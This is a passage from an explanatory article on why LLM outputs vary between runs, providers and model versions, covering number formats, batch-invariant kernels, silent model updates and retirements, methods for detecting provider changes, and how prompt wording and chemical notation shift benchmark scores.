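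Longer outputs are much more likely to differ between runs. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being swapped for another, a five-token answer giving only a band gap would change in about 0.05% of runs. If a reasoning model wrote 10,000 tokens of working first, the text would diverge somewhere in 63% of runs. Many of these changes would be harmless, such as "that" instead of "the", and the final number might still be the same.

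The share of final answers that change can therefore be small. Xin and colleagues used SGLang, a popular program for serving models, to answer 1,319 school mathematics problems. Varying only the server load changed 33 of the answers, or 2.5%.

### Why temperature zero and a fixed seed are not enough

A seed is the starting value for a pseudo-random number generator, the program that supplies the numbers used in sampling. The same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers. Greedy decoding doesn't use these numbers, so setting a seed at temperature zero has no effect on which token is chosen.

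At higher temperatures, the seed fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes sampling as a lookup on the interval from 0 to 1, where the length of each token's section equals its probability. For the pair above, if "know" comes first, "have" comes second and the seed gives the number 0.48, the software picks "know" in the first run because "know" covers 0 to 0.4975. In the second run, "know" covers only 0 to 0.4664, so the software picks "have" with the same seed.

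Programming frameworks such as PyTorch also have a setting that allows only deterministic operations. This prevents the rare operations whose result depends on which core finishes first. But it doesn't fix the batch size or chip type, and Yuan and colleagues warn that outputs can still vary with the setting on.

Sometimes the input has changed without the user noticing. For example, the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that when a series of tests ran past midnight, the date change alone could make outputs from different GPUs diverge on up to 37.6% of the prompts where they would otherwise have matched. This looked like a hardware effect until they held the date constant. A provider may also change a hosted model between runs, and setting the seed or temperature cannot prevent that.

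### Twelve set-ups and three number formats

Yuan and colleagues tested how much these effects change benchmark scores. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which write out long reasoning before they answer. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, one for each combination of GPU type (A100 or L40S), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32), and repeated all the runs in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems, AIME'24 and MATH500, and three sets of programming problems.

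Each model received the same prompts in all 12 set-ups, so ideally its accuracy would not have changed. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points.

| Problems and format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, BF16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
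| AIME'24, FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME'24, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, BF16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH500, FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH500, FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

The largest figure, 9.15 points, amounts to just under three problems, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. In the six set-ups with A100 chips, the first model solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16 and 13 every time in FP32. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.59 points or less for every model. On the programming problems, it was between 0.4 and 2.3 points.

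AIME'24 is also too small to show whether FP16 is better than BF16. The second reasoning model's accuracy varied more in FP16, and the first model's accuracy varied about twice as much on L40S chips as on A100 chips, even though its token probabilities were slightly steadier on the L40S. Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern in accuracy when they separated the effects of chip type, number of chips and batch size. They consider token probabilities more informative, because a change in probability affects accuracy only if it changes which token the model picks and the new token leads to a different answer.

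The texts themselves show a much clearer difference between the formats. These are the results for the first model on MATH500.

| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the texts diverged | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average position of the first differing token | 65 | 395 | 1,826 |

The token probabilities fit this pattern. For the same model and problems, they varied about seven times less in FP16 than in BF16, close to the factor of eight expected from FP16's three extra binary digits. The other influences were weaker. Probabilities varied slightly less with larger batches. Using four GPUs instead of two generally increased the variation on L40S chips but often reduced it on A100 chips.

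The two tables also show that a model's accuracy can be stable even when its texts vary widely. In BF16, the first model wrote different texts for nearly every MATH500 problem, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point. Many of the different texts probably reached the same answer, and some gains and losses would have cancelled out, as they do in flip rates.

The length of the answers varied too. On AIME'24 in BF16, the number of tokens per answer had an average standard deviation of over 9,000 for both reasoning models, compared with 211 and 119 for the other two. The length limits exaggerate this difference, since the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. But Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most probable tokens often had very similar probabilities in the reasoning models, which makes them more likely to swap ranks.

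The models were small and worked on mathematics and code, so the figures don't directly apply to predicting band gaps or labelling speeches. The cause is more general, though, because any model that runs in BF16 on shared hardware does the same kind of arithmetic. A scientist could measure the effect on a particular task by running the same inputs with two batch sizes and counting the answers that change.

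### Remedies and their cost

One way to deal with rounding is to make the errors so small that they rarely swap two tokens. The other is to fix the order of the additions so that the errors are the same every time.

The simplest version of the first approach is to run the model in FP32. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters then take up 32 gigabytes instead of 16. Yuan and colleagues estimate that FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before the multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than FP32. On AIME'24, it produced the same score as FP32 in all six set-ups with A100 chips.

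Cooper and colleagues identify two weaknesses in LayerCast. The GPU writes out an FP32 copy of each layer and then reads it back, so LayerCast saves storage but is still slow. The order of the additions also depends on the chip, so outputs from different chips usually agree but may not. Their system, ReproFuse, converts the weights inside the multiplication kernel and always adds in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. In seven test cases, its results were identical to the last bit on the A100, L40S and H100. This guarantee covers the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, but not the remaining operations, such as attention (the step in which the model combines information from different parts of the text).

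The batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines Lab take the second approach and keep the order of additions the same for every batch size. For example, if attention adds up 1,000 stored entries, an ordinary kernel might split them into four groups of 250 at one load and two groups of 500 at another. The batch-invariant kernel always splits them into three groups of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. However, the kernels don't make results match across different types of chip.

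Other developers have built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang that uses the same idea, and vLLM, another serving program, has a similar mode. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) keep most of the fast standard kernels but always give them a batch of the same shape, so the order of operations stays the same. Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, lets the server use fast kernels that are each batch-invariant and stops it from switching between them as the batch changes.

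| Remedy | What it protects against | Measured cost or saving |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Most swaps, whatever their cause | About twice the memory and time of BF16 (Yuan and colleagues) |
| LayerCast | Most swaps, whatever their cause | 34% less memory than FP32 (Yuan and colleagues) |
| ReproFuse | Differences between three types of chip, in the linear layers | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast (Cooper and colleagues) |
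| First batch-invariant kernels | Changes in the batch | 42 to 55 seconds for a job that normally takes 26 (Thinking Machines Lab) |
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | Changes in the batch | 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token (Xin and colleagues) |
| Fixed batch shape | Changes in the batch | 5.4% to 6.9% more time (*BlockLock*) |
| Detent | Changes in the batch | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token (Xin and colleagues) |

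The developers of each new method measured it themselves, on different models and hardware, so small differences between rows mean little. Detent also needs tuning for the kind of traffic a server receives, and it could take more than four times as long with settings tuned for a different kind.

The slowdown from requiring deterministic answers depends on what other requests the server is handling. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with 11 requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. The whole batch had to go through the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%. The paper proposes generating text quickly in the normal way, rechecking it in a fixed batch shape, and redoing any part that doesn't match. Only the requests that need determinism then require the extra work.

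A laboratory with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't have this problem, and might not mind if a one-hour job took two hours. It can also avoid most batching effects without special software by sending prompts to a private server one at a time, so that the batch size never changes. This is slow for a large dataset, and a second laboratory would still need the same type of chip and the same software versions to get identical output.

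### Does forced determinism hide uncertainty?

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that identical outputs are the wrong goal. A language model computes probabilities for many possible answers, and reporting one fixed answer discards that information. In the earlier band gap example, greedy decoding would return 3.2 every time, and the output would not show that half the probability was on other digits.

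They report several ways in which deterministic tests mislead. Rare but dangerous answers don't appear in a single greedy run. Methods that improve a model's reasoning by sampling several solutions and taking a vote lose accuracy if every solution is the same. Models that seemed perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the wording changed. This last result is weaker evidence against determinism, because a tester can reword a prompt and still use greedy decoding.

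Joshi and colleagues prefer what they call distributional reproducibility, where individual answers vary but the frequency of each answer stays the same across sets of runs. They also value semantic stability, where the meaning stays the same even if the wording varies. They accept that exact repetition is useful for finding software faults and for some scientific audits.

Much of their case is against using only one answer per prompt, but exact repetition doesn't require that. Hydari and Iqbal explain why sampled text can also be repeatable. If two copies of a model have the same weights, prompt and seed, and their arithmetic is identical, they compute the same probabilities for the first token. The seed gives both the same random number, so they pick the same token. They then have the same text and the same next random number, so the second token matches too, and so on to the end.

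Replaying a sampled output from its seed requires identical arithmetic, which batch-invariant software provides. Xin and colleagues showed that sampled outputs from models of up to 70 billion parameters could be replayed exactly, even when the other requests in the batch were different. A laboratory could therefore sample 100 band gaps at temperature 1, record the seeds and publish the whole distribution. Another laboratory with a matching set-up could then regenerate every value.

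Rounding errors are also a poor measure of a model's uncertainty. The 992-to-8 split between "Queens" and "New York City" came from greedy decoding, so it reflects how often rounding put each of two nearly tied continuations first, rather than the probabilities the model gave them. Yuan and colleagues similarly point out that error bars can overstate a model's own uncertainty if they include variation from the hardware.

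*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility "a tractable engineering problem". The results with batch-invariant kernels support this for people who control the server. Users of a hosted model generally can't choose its kernels or batches, so distributional reproducibility is a more realistic goal for them. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling many times and reporting the mean with error bars if computing power allows, and using FP32 for a single greedy run.

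In their data, the first reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across the six A100 set-ups with greedy decoding in BF16. Averaging 64 BF16 runs sampled at temperature 0.7 reduced it to 0.4 points. With the same sampling and averaging, the standard deviation for FP32 was 0.7 points, so the higher precision no longer gave a visible advantage.

In FP32, accuracy averaged about 54% over those 64 runs, while the single greedy run scored 43% in every set-up. The gap is only about three problems, and some of it may be luck. Even so, the perfectly repeatable greedy score gave a misleading impression of how often the model solves these problems when it samples its answers.

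## What happens when a hosted model changes or is withdrawn?

Deterministic software makes answers repeatable only while the model stays the same. Users of a hosted model can't ensure that, because the provider decides which model runs under a given name. Providers change models to cut costs, fix faults or block misuse, and eventually shut them down.

### What can change behind an unchanged name

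| What changes | Can a user detect it? |
|---|---|
| The weights that a name points to | Yes, if the provider announces it. Otherwise only by comparing answers over time |
| The number format of the weights | Rarely from a few answers, but a comparison with a trusted copy can reveal it |
| Serving software and default settings | Only through a shift in the answers, unless a fault produces obvious nonsense |
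| Hidden instructions | Only through a shift in the answers |
| Safety filters | Partly, because a refusal is visible but its cause may not be |
| Availability | Yes, because requests fail after the shutdown date |

Some model names are aliases, which the provider can move from one snapshot (a fixed version of a model) to another. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documentation of nine model developers and seven hosts (companies that serve models through their own computers). DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months, across ten documented releases. OpenAI moved its alias chat-latest to a new snapshot on 24 November 2026 and warned that it would keep doing so. But Willison (2025) called an earlier alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, risky to build on because it tended to change without warning.

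A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is safer, since it should always refer to the same snapshot. All nine developers offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of the snapshots behind their aliases. Even with a dated name, users have to trust the provider not to change the model. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders check whether the weights, hidden instructions and filters in use match those in its published safety tests.

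Hosts disclose even less about number formats. Together AI was the only one of the seven to state the format for each model. It serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq, another host, doesn't state its format for the same model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that storing weights with fewer digits changes the distribution of answers only slightly, so a user is unlikely to notice.

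Faults in serving software can also go unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed several from 2025 that went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). The symptoms included Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, which are much easier to spot than a wrong digit in a band gap would have been.

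Default settings can matter as much as faults. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that one model's developer applies a presence penalty of about 1.5. A presence penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared in the answer. At temperature 1, a penalty of 1.5 cuts a used token's probability relative to an unused one by a factor of about 4.5 (e^1.5). If a scientist asked the model to label 50 speeches in one answer, this setting would discourage it from repeating a label.

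Hidden instructions are text that the provider adds to every prompt. Altered instructions reached users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X three times in 2025. Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's own service does not apply the same filters, so one service could answer a question about a toxic compound that the other refuses.

### Eighteen months of the same band gap questions

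Venugopal and colleagues measured how much such changes might affect a scientific task. They sent identical band gap questions to four GPT models at intervals over 18 months, ending in December 2025. They asked each question ten times and kept the most common answer. They scored the answers by root mean square error, which gives large mistakes more weight because it squares each error before averaging.

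| Model | Mean error over the period | Largest deviation from that mean | The same deviation in eV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned GPT model | 0.84 eV | 13% | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% | 0.82 |

The fine-tuned model had received further training on band gaps. Its deviation was larger than GPT-4's as a percentage but slightly smaller in electronvolts.

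Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% to an endpoint change on 20 November 2024, the day OpenAI released a new GPT-4o snapshot. The date of the jump is better established than its cause. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI moved the name "gpt-4o" to the new snapshot, but a user on OpenAI's forum wrote after the release, in *Feedback on gpt-4o-2024-11-20*, that the name still pointed to the August snapshot. If so, either the tracking reached the new snapshot some other way or something else changed on the same day. The paper calls the update undocumented, but also cites OpenAI's page about the snapshot.

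The smaller deviations might be run-to-run variation, since the paper gives no error bars for the individual dates. A rough calculation shows what that would take. If a model's answer to each question varies independently between dates with a standard deviation $s$, the error over $N$ questions varies by about

$$\text{SD of the error} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.5 eV. This is probably an overestimate, because the untuned models gave fairly consistent answers over ten runs and each recorded answer is the most common of ten. The test set contains about 7,700 crystals. If the tracking used all of them, chance would move the error by only 0.006 eV, and GPT-4's deviation of 0.12 eV, about twenty times as large, would be too large to be chance.

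Chance could explain more if the question set were much smaller. Across a dozen dates, the largest deviation is typically about two standard deviations, so a set of 70 questions would be small enough for chance to produce GPT-4's 9% deviation or the fine-tuned model's 13%, even if the models had not changed. GPT-3.5's deviation of 0.46 eV would still be hard to explain by chance.

A few very wrong answers could also change the error. If the error on 100 questions were 1.3 eV, one more answer that was off by 13 eV would raise it to 1.8 eV, but with 7,700 questions the same answer would raise it by less than 1%.

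All four models are now old. *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* scores 129 on the capability index of the research organisation Epoch AI, where the best score is 173, and ranks 167th of 248 models. The percentages therefore can't be applied to current models, but providers still move aliases and update their software, so checks are still needed.

### The same open weights at different providers

Open weights don't guarantee stable answers if someone else runs the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints, each a single model served by one of ten providers, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models.

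Part of the reason is that Chauvin and colleagues watched more open-weight models, so rates are a fairer comparison. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years (an endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for one year), or about one change per endpoint every four years. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about one per endpoint every year. Lambda and Nebius, two of the providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted, declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

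The monitoring found no suspected changes in OpenAI's endpoints over 6.9 endpoint-years. This makes steady drift in its models a less likely explanation for the smaller band gap deviations, but doesn't rule it out, because the monitoring covered a shorter period and largely different models, and its threshold was high enough to miss small shifts.

Providers of the same model also differ at any given time. *API-TAIL* examined 36 endpoints that served either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. Ten of them used 4-bit weights, documented adding their own hidden instructions, or ignored the temperature that the user requested. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving another open-weight model, Kimi K2. Some matched the reference version by only 61 to 72% on coarse measures of tool calling. A paper that names an open-weight model but not its host therefore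 leaves out part of the set-up.

### Retirement

A model's retirement is the easiest change to notice and the hardest to work around. OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns, *Deprecations*, gave 23 October 2026 as the last day for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and their fine-tuned versions, and 14 January 2027 for the remaining GPT-4o snapshots. After that, nobody can repeat the 18-month study through OpenAI's standard service, even with the original prompts and code.

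| Snapshot | Shutdown date | Time since the date in its name |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months |

The lifetimes seem to be getting shorter, but the table includes only models with an announced shutdown date, and some recent models without one may last longer. Sixteen months is short for research. If a group began a six-month experiment when GPT-5 was released and a journal took another ten months to publish the results, the model would be shut down as the paper came out.

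Providers may give little notice before withdrawing a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but its schedule lists 14 October 2026 as the notice date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, three months before their shutdown. Some customers may be able to keep using a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity.

Fine-tuned models are a particular problem for scientists because they shut down along with the model they are based on. A laboratory that fine-tuned a GPT model on its own measurements would still have the data to train a replacement, but it may not be able to do so at OpenAI, which stops accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from its remaining eligible customers on 6 January 2027.

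A model may remain available on another host after its developer retires it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. This can give other researchers a few more months to check a result, although the other host's filters and settings may differ.

### Detecting a change with probe questions

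A user can detect changes by sending a fixed set of probe questions on a schedule and comparing the answers with stored ones. For a band gap project, the probes could be 400 crystals outside the main study. The laboratory would first run them several times, at different hours of the day, to measure ordinary variation. With $s$ at 0.5 eV as before, chance would move the error by about 0.025 eV on each date, so a shift of 0.1 eV would stand out.

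Such a test is directly relevant to the task, but running it every hour would be expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed a cheaper way to detect model changes in services that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. They send the single letter "x" as a prompt and request one token in reply. They average each candidate token's log probability over several requests, compare the averages from two periods, and use a shuffling test to check whether chance could explain the difference.

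Hourly checks for changes in a hosted model's log probabilities cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a test based on 100 algebra questions. In experiments with small open models, the log probability method could detect a single step of further training. However, it can't identify the cause of a change, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned the log probabilities it needs.

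In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published a method for detecting model changes from output text alone, using prompts for which the two most probable first tokens are nearly tied. These near-ties make answers unrepeatable when rounding varies, but they also make the output very sensitive to other changes in the model. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and an update raises one score by 0.05. At temperature 0.1, that token's chance of being chosen, relative to the other, rises from 50% to about 62%. At temperature 0.01, it rises to more than 99%. If one token had started far ahead, the update would have had no visible effect.

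The software sends random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. For most of the commercial services tested, it found enough of these prompts in fewer than 1,500 requests. Later, it sends the same prompts again and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

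These alarms react to changes that may not affect the scientific task. *You've Changed* (2025), which compares generated text over time, acknowledges that detecting a change with its method has limited value by itself. A laboratory could run a cheap alarm daily and repeat its 400 band gap questions whenever the alarm goes off. It should also repeat them occasionally without an alarm, since a change that affects only long answers might not alter the first token.

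The provider's terms may hinder benchmarking. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied either restrict it explicitly or have broader rules against competing products that could cover it.

### Comparing a provider with a trusted copy

With an open-weight model, a user can compare the provider's output with that of a trusted copy whose weights and settings are known. Checking for identical text doesn't work well, because rounding and batching make even copies that are run correctly diverge on the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR, instead measures how far each of the provider's tokens is from the one the trusted copy would have picked.

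Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total. The checker feeds the provider's complete answer into the trusted copy, which computes the scores at every position, and then adds the random numbers from the seed that the provider used. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $g_i$ is its random number, $T$ is the temperature and $t$ is the token the provider returned, the difference is

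$$\delta = \max_i (z_i + T g_i) - (z_t + T g_t)$$

The difference is zero if the trusted copy would have picked the same token. At temperature zero, sampling uses no random numbers, so the checker doesn't need the seed. Suppose the trusted copy gives the digits 2, 1 and 4 scores of 18.0, 17.9 and 15.0. If the provider returned 1, the difference from the top score is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it returned 4, the difference is 3.0, which is much more suspicious.

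A single token is weak evidence, so the checker caps extreme differences and averages over many tokens. It then compares this average with averages from set-ups known to run the model as claimed. More than 98% of tokens matched between such set-ups. With 300 tokens, DiFR distinguished 4-bit copies from these set-ups almost perfectly.

Smaller changes are harder to detect when hardware differs. For one Qwen model, unaltered copies on two types of chip differed enough to partly hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The same change was easy to detect when the chips matched.

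*API-TAIL* aims to detect providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. It first finds the temperature at which the trusted copy best accounts for all the answers together, which corrects for most legitimate differences in settings. It then counts the answers that are still very improbable. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. When another model had written 10% of the answers, its detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 tests. But it never detected the switch in one test, where the substitute was an older Qwen release from the developer's own platform.

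Two providers that pass this audit may still give a scientist different results. The audit is designed to allow different temperatures, penalties and hidden instructions, any of which could change a label or a band gap in the output.

### A frozen model or a stronger one?

The safest choice for long-term reproducibility is to store an open-weight model and run it privately. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall studied, only Replicate comes close to this. It identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from the version's contents, and keeps old versions available. A user who records the hash can later check that the stored version has not changed.

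The main drawback of using an open-weight model is that a hosted one may give better answers. Venugopal and colleagues' results suggest that the size of this gap depends on whether the laboratory has training data. After fine-tuning, the open-weight Llama-3-70B had a band gap error of 0.70 eV, and the best hosted model, GPT-4.1-mini, had an error of 0.71 eV. Fine-tuning had cut Llama's error by 72% and GPT-4.1-mini's by 47%, so Llama was much worse beforehand. Fine-tuning also reduced the GPT family's lead in identifying crystal systems from more than 20 percentage points to between 5 and 10. These models are old, and the gap between current ones could be larger or smaller.

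Running a large model also requires expensive hardware. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, which is more memory than many GPUs have.

For a screening project that will add new crystals for years, a frozen model is worth some loss of accuracy, because early and late predictions would not be comparable if the model changed halfway through. For a one-off job, such as labeling 5,000 speeches in an afternoon, a political scientist could reasonably use the strongest hosted model, check a sample by hand and save every answer. Once the provider retires the model, nobody can generate the labels again, but anyone with the saved file can still check them against the speeches and rerun the statistics.

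## Do answers survive a change of wording or chemical notation?

A stored model's weights stay fixed, but a second laboratory might phrase the prompt differently, or give a molecule's name where the first gave a string of symbols. The model may then answer differently, although a chemist would treat both versions as the same question.

### Why equivalent inputs differ to a model

Chemists can write ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, in several ways.

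| Notation | Ethanol |
|---|---|
| SMILES, starting from a carbon atom | CCO |
| SMILES, starting from the oxygen atom | OCC |
| IUPAC name | ethanol |
| InChI | InChI=1S/C2H6O/c1-2-3/h3H,2H2,1H3 |

SMILES represents a molecule as a line of text by following a path from atom to atom, usually leaving out the hydrogens. The path can start at any atom, so one molecule has many valid SMILES strings. IUPAC names follow the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. An InChI gives the formula, then how the atoms connect, then the number of hydrogens on each atom.

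A model receives these inputs as tokens, and the four versions of ethanol share few tokens. Nothing in the model's design marks CCO and OCC as the same molecule, so it has to learn this from its training text. The forms also differ in how often and where they appear in that text. "Ethanol" appears in recipes, safety sheets and articles about fuel, often beside facts about the substance, while SMILES strings appear mostly in databases. "OCC" is also the abbreviation of a US bank regulator.

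*Where to cut, how deep* (2026) measures the share of a molecule's tokens that change when software rewrites its SMILES string. Of the four kinds of rewriting it compares, switching to another chemistry program had the smallest effect, and writing out every hydrogen, which turns CCO into [CH3][CH2][OH], had the largest.

Notations also differ in length. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) split the written forms of 1,000 molecules into tokens for a Qwen3 model. A typical molecule took 28 tokens in standard SMILES, 47 as an IUPAC name and 101 in SELFIES, a notation designed so that every string describes a valid molecule.

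### Four wordings of one toxicity question

Inae, Gunn and colleagues (2026), in *ChemDIRT*, tested 23 models on 4,484 questions in 33 task settings. The questions cover eight kinds of reasoning:

- description, such as counting rings
- classification, such as labelling a compound toxic or safe
- design, such as writing the structure that matches a name
- analysis, which means answering questions in prose
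- regression, such as predicting solubility
- computation, such as balancing an equation
- mechanism, such as predicting the product of a reaction
- relations, such as picking the heavier of two molecules

For each of 27 of the 33 settings, Inae and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten prompts, checked by hand that all ten had the same meaning, and used the first four. In the description, relational and molecular-weight tasks, they paired each of the four prompts with both SMILES strings and IUPAC names, making eight conditions.

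In the ClinTox task, models must say whether a compound failed clinical trials because it was toxic. The table shows the accuracy of ten of the models on the task's 148 molecules, averaged over the four prompts.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-R | 90.9% | 0.3 |
| ChemLLM | 90.5% | 0.0 |
| ChemDFM-v2 | 90.2% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2 | 81.8% | 10.3 |
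| ChemDFM | 70.3% | 14.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.7% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 65.4% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 | 51.5% | 38.4 |
| Falcon | 28.0% | 31.4 |
| Galactica | 9.5% | 0.0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy was 23.6% with its worst prompt and 89.9% with its best, so a benchmark that used a single prompt could have ranked it near the bottom or near the top, depending on the prompt. Llama 3's accuracy ranged from 9.5% to 90.5%. Inae and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies when the same prompt is rerun, so ordinary variation between runs may account for part of the smaller spreads, but it is very unlikely to explain Llama 3's 81-point gap.

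The four prompts don't all mean exactly the same thing. One uses the phrase "due to toxicity" for why a compound failed its trials, while another uses "exhibits clinical trial toxicity". A drug can have toxic effects in a trial and still be approved, so a careful reader might answer the two questions differently for a few compounds, but this would not account for most of the 148.

Wording mattered much less when the answer was a whole structure. ChemDFM-R converted 77.7% of IUPAC names into the correct SMILES, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across prompts, and GPT-5.6 Luna converted 15.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.1. For numerical answers, the effect of wording depended on the property. GPT-5.6 Luna's average error was 1.01 ± 0.02 for lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water) but 29 ± 46 for solubility. Real solubilities span only about a dozen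 units on the scale used, so at least one prompt must have produced some numbers far outside the real range.

ChemDIRT probably understates what reasoning models can do, because it limits them to 256 tokens, including their working. Other models are limited to 128. *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026) reports that GPT-5, even at low reasoning effort, used an average of 1,854 tokens to answer a question about a SMILES string.

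### A steady score can hide a constant answer

ChemLLM scored 90.5% on ClinTox with every prompt. This consistency may not show robustness, because the model would get the same score by calling every compound safe if 90.5% of the compounds were safe.

Inae and colleagues don't state how many of the 148 compounds are toxic, but the scores suggest that 14 are toxic and 134 are safe. Four models (ChemLLM, ChemVLM-8B, Gemma 2 and Qwen3) scored exactly 90.5% (134 correct answers) with every prompt, and two (Galactica and DeepSeek-R1-Direct) scored exactly 9.5% (14 correct answers). The most likely explanation is that the first four always answered "safe" and the other two always answered "toxic".

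The other classification tasks support this.

| Question about the compound | ChemLLM | Galactica | ChemDFM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it fail trials because of toxicity? (ClinTox) | 90.5% | 9.5% | 90.9% |
| Does it pass from the blood into the brain? (BBBP) | 23.0% | 77.0% | 84.1% |
| Does it block an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease? (BACE) | 54.6% | 45.4% | 68.8% |
| Does it inhibit HIV? | 70.0% | 30.0% | 72.5% |

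The scores of ChemLLM and Galactica add up to 100% in every row, and none of them changed with the prompt, so ChemLLM almost certainly answered "no" to everything and Galactica "yes". "No" is the more common answer for toxicity but the rarer one for passage into the brain, where ChemLLM scored only 23%. ChemLLM was therefore not choosing the more common label for each task. This inference is less certain for the HIV row, because another table in the paper gives ChemLLM 95% on the selected HIV compounds.

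ChemDFM-R's 90.9% on ClinTox is an average of 134.5 correct answers, 0.5 more than it would get by answering "safe" every time. This score therefore doesn't show that ChemDFM-R can recognise toxic compounds. Its scores on BBBP and BACE are better evidence of ability, since they are well above what either constant answer would get. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on toxic compounds and its accuracy on safe ones, would show whether the model does better than a constant answer, which always scores 50%.

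Llama 3's highest and lowest scores match the two scores a model would get by giving the same answer, "toxic" or "safe", for every compound. Its mean and standard deviation imply that the other two prompts scored about 17% and 89%. So two prompts led it to call most compounds toxic, and two led it to call most of them safe. The wording seems to have changed its default answer, and the molecules seem to have had little influence.

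Measures of consistency have the same weakness. Yan, Chen and Cho (2025), in *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*, a study that ChemDIRT cites, measured how often a model gives the same answer for a molecule's SMILES string and its IUPAC name. They subtract the agreement expected by chance. If a share $q$ of the answers are "safe", two independent random answers agree with probability

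$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

With $q$ at 92.4%, chance agreement is about 86%. A Mistral model with further training gave the same ClinTox answer for both notations 100% of the time, for an adjusted score of 14.1 points. But its accuracy was 92.4% with either notation, which is what a model that always answered "safe" would score if 92.4% of the compounds were safe. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't correct for this, because a constant answer still gets the highest possible adjusted score.

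### The best notation depends on the question

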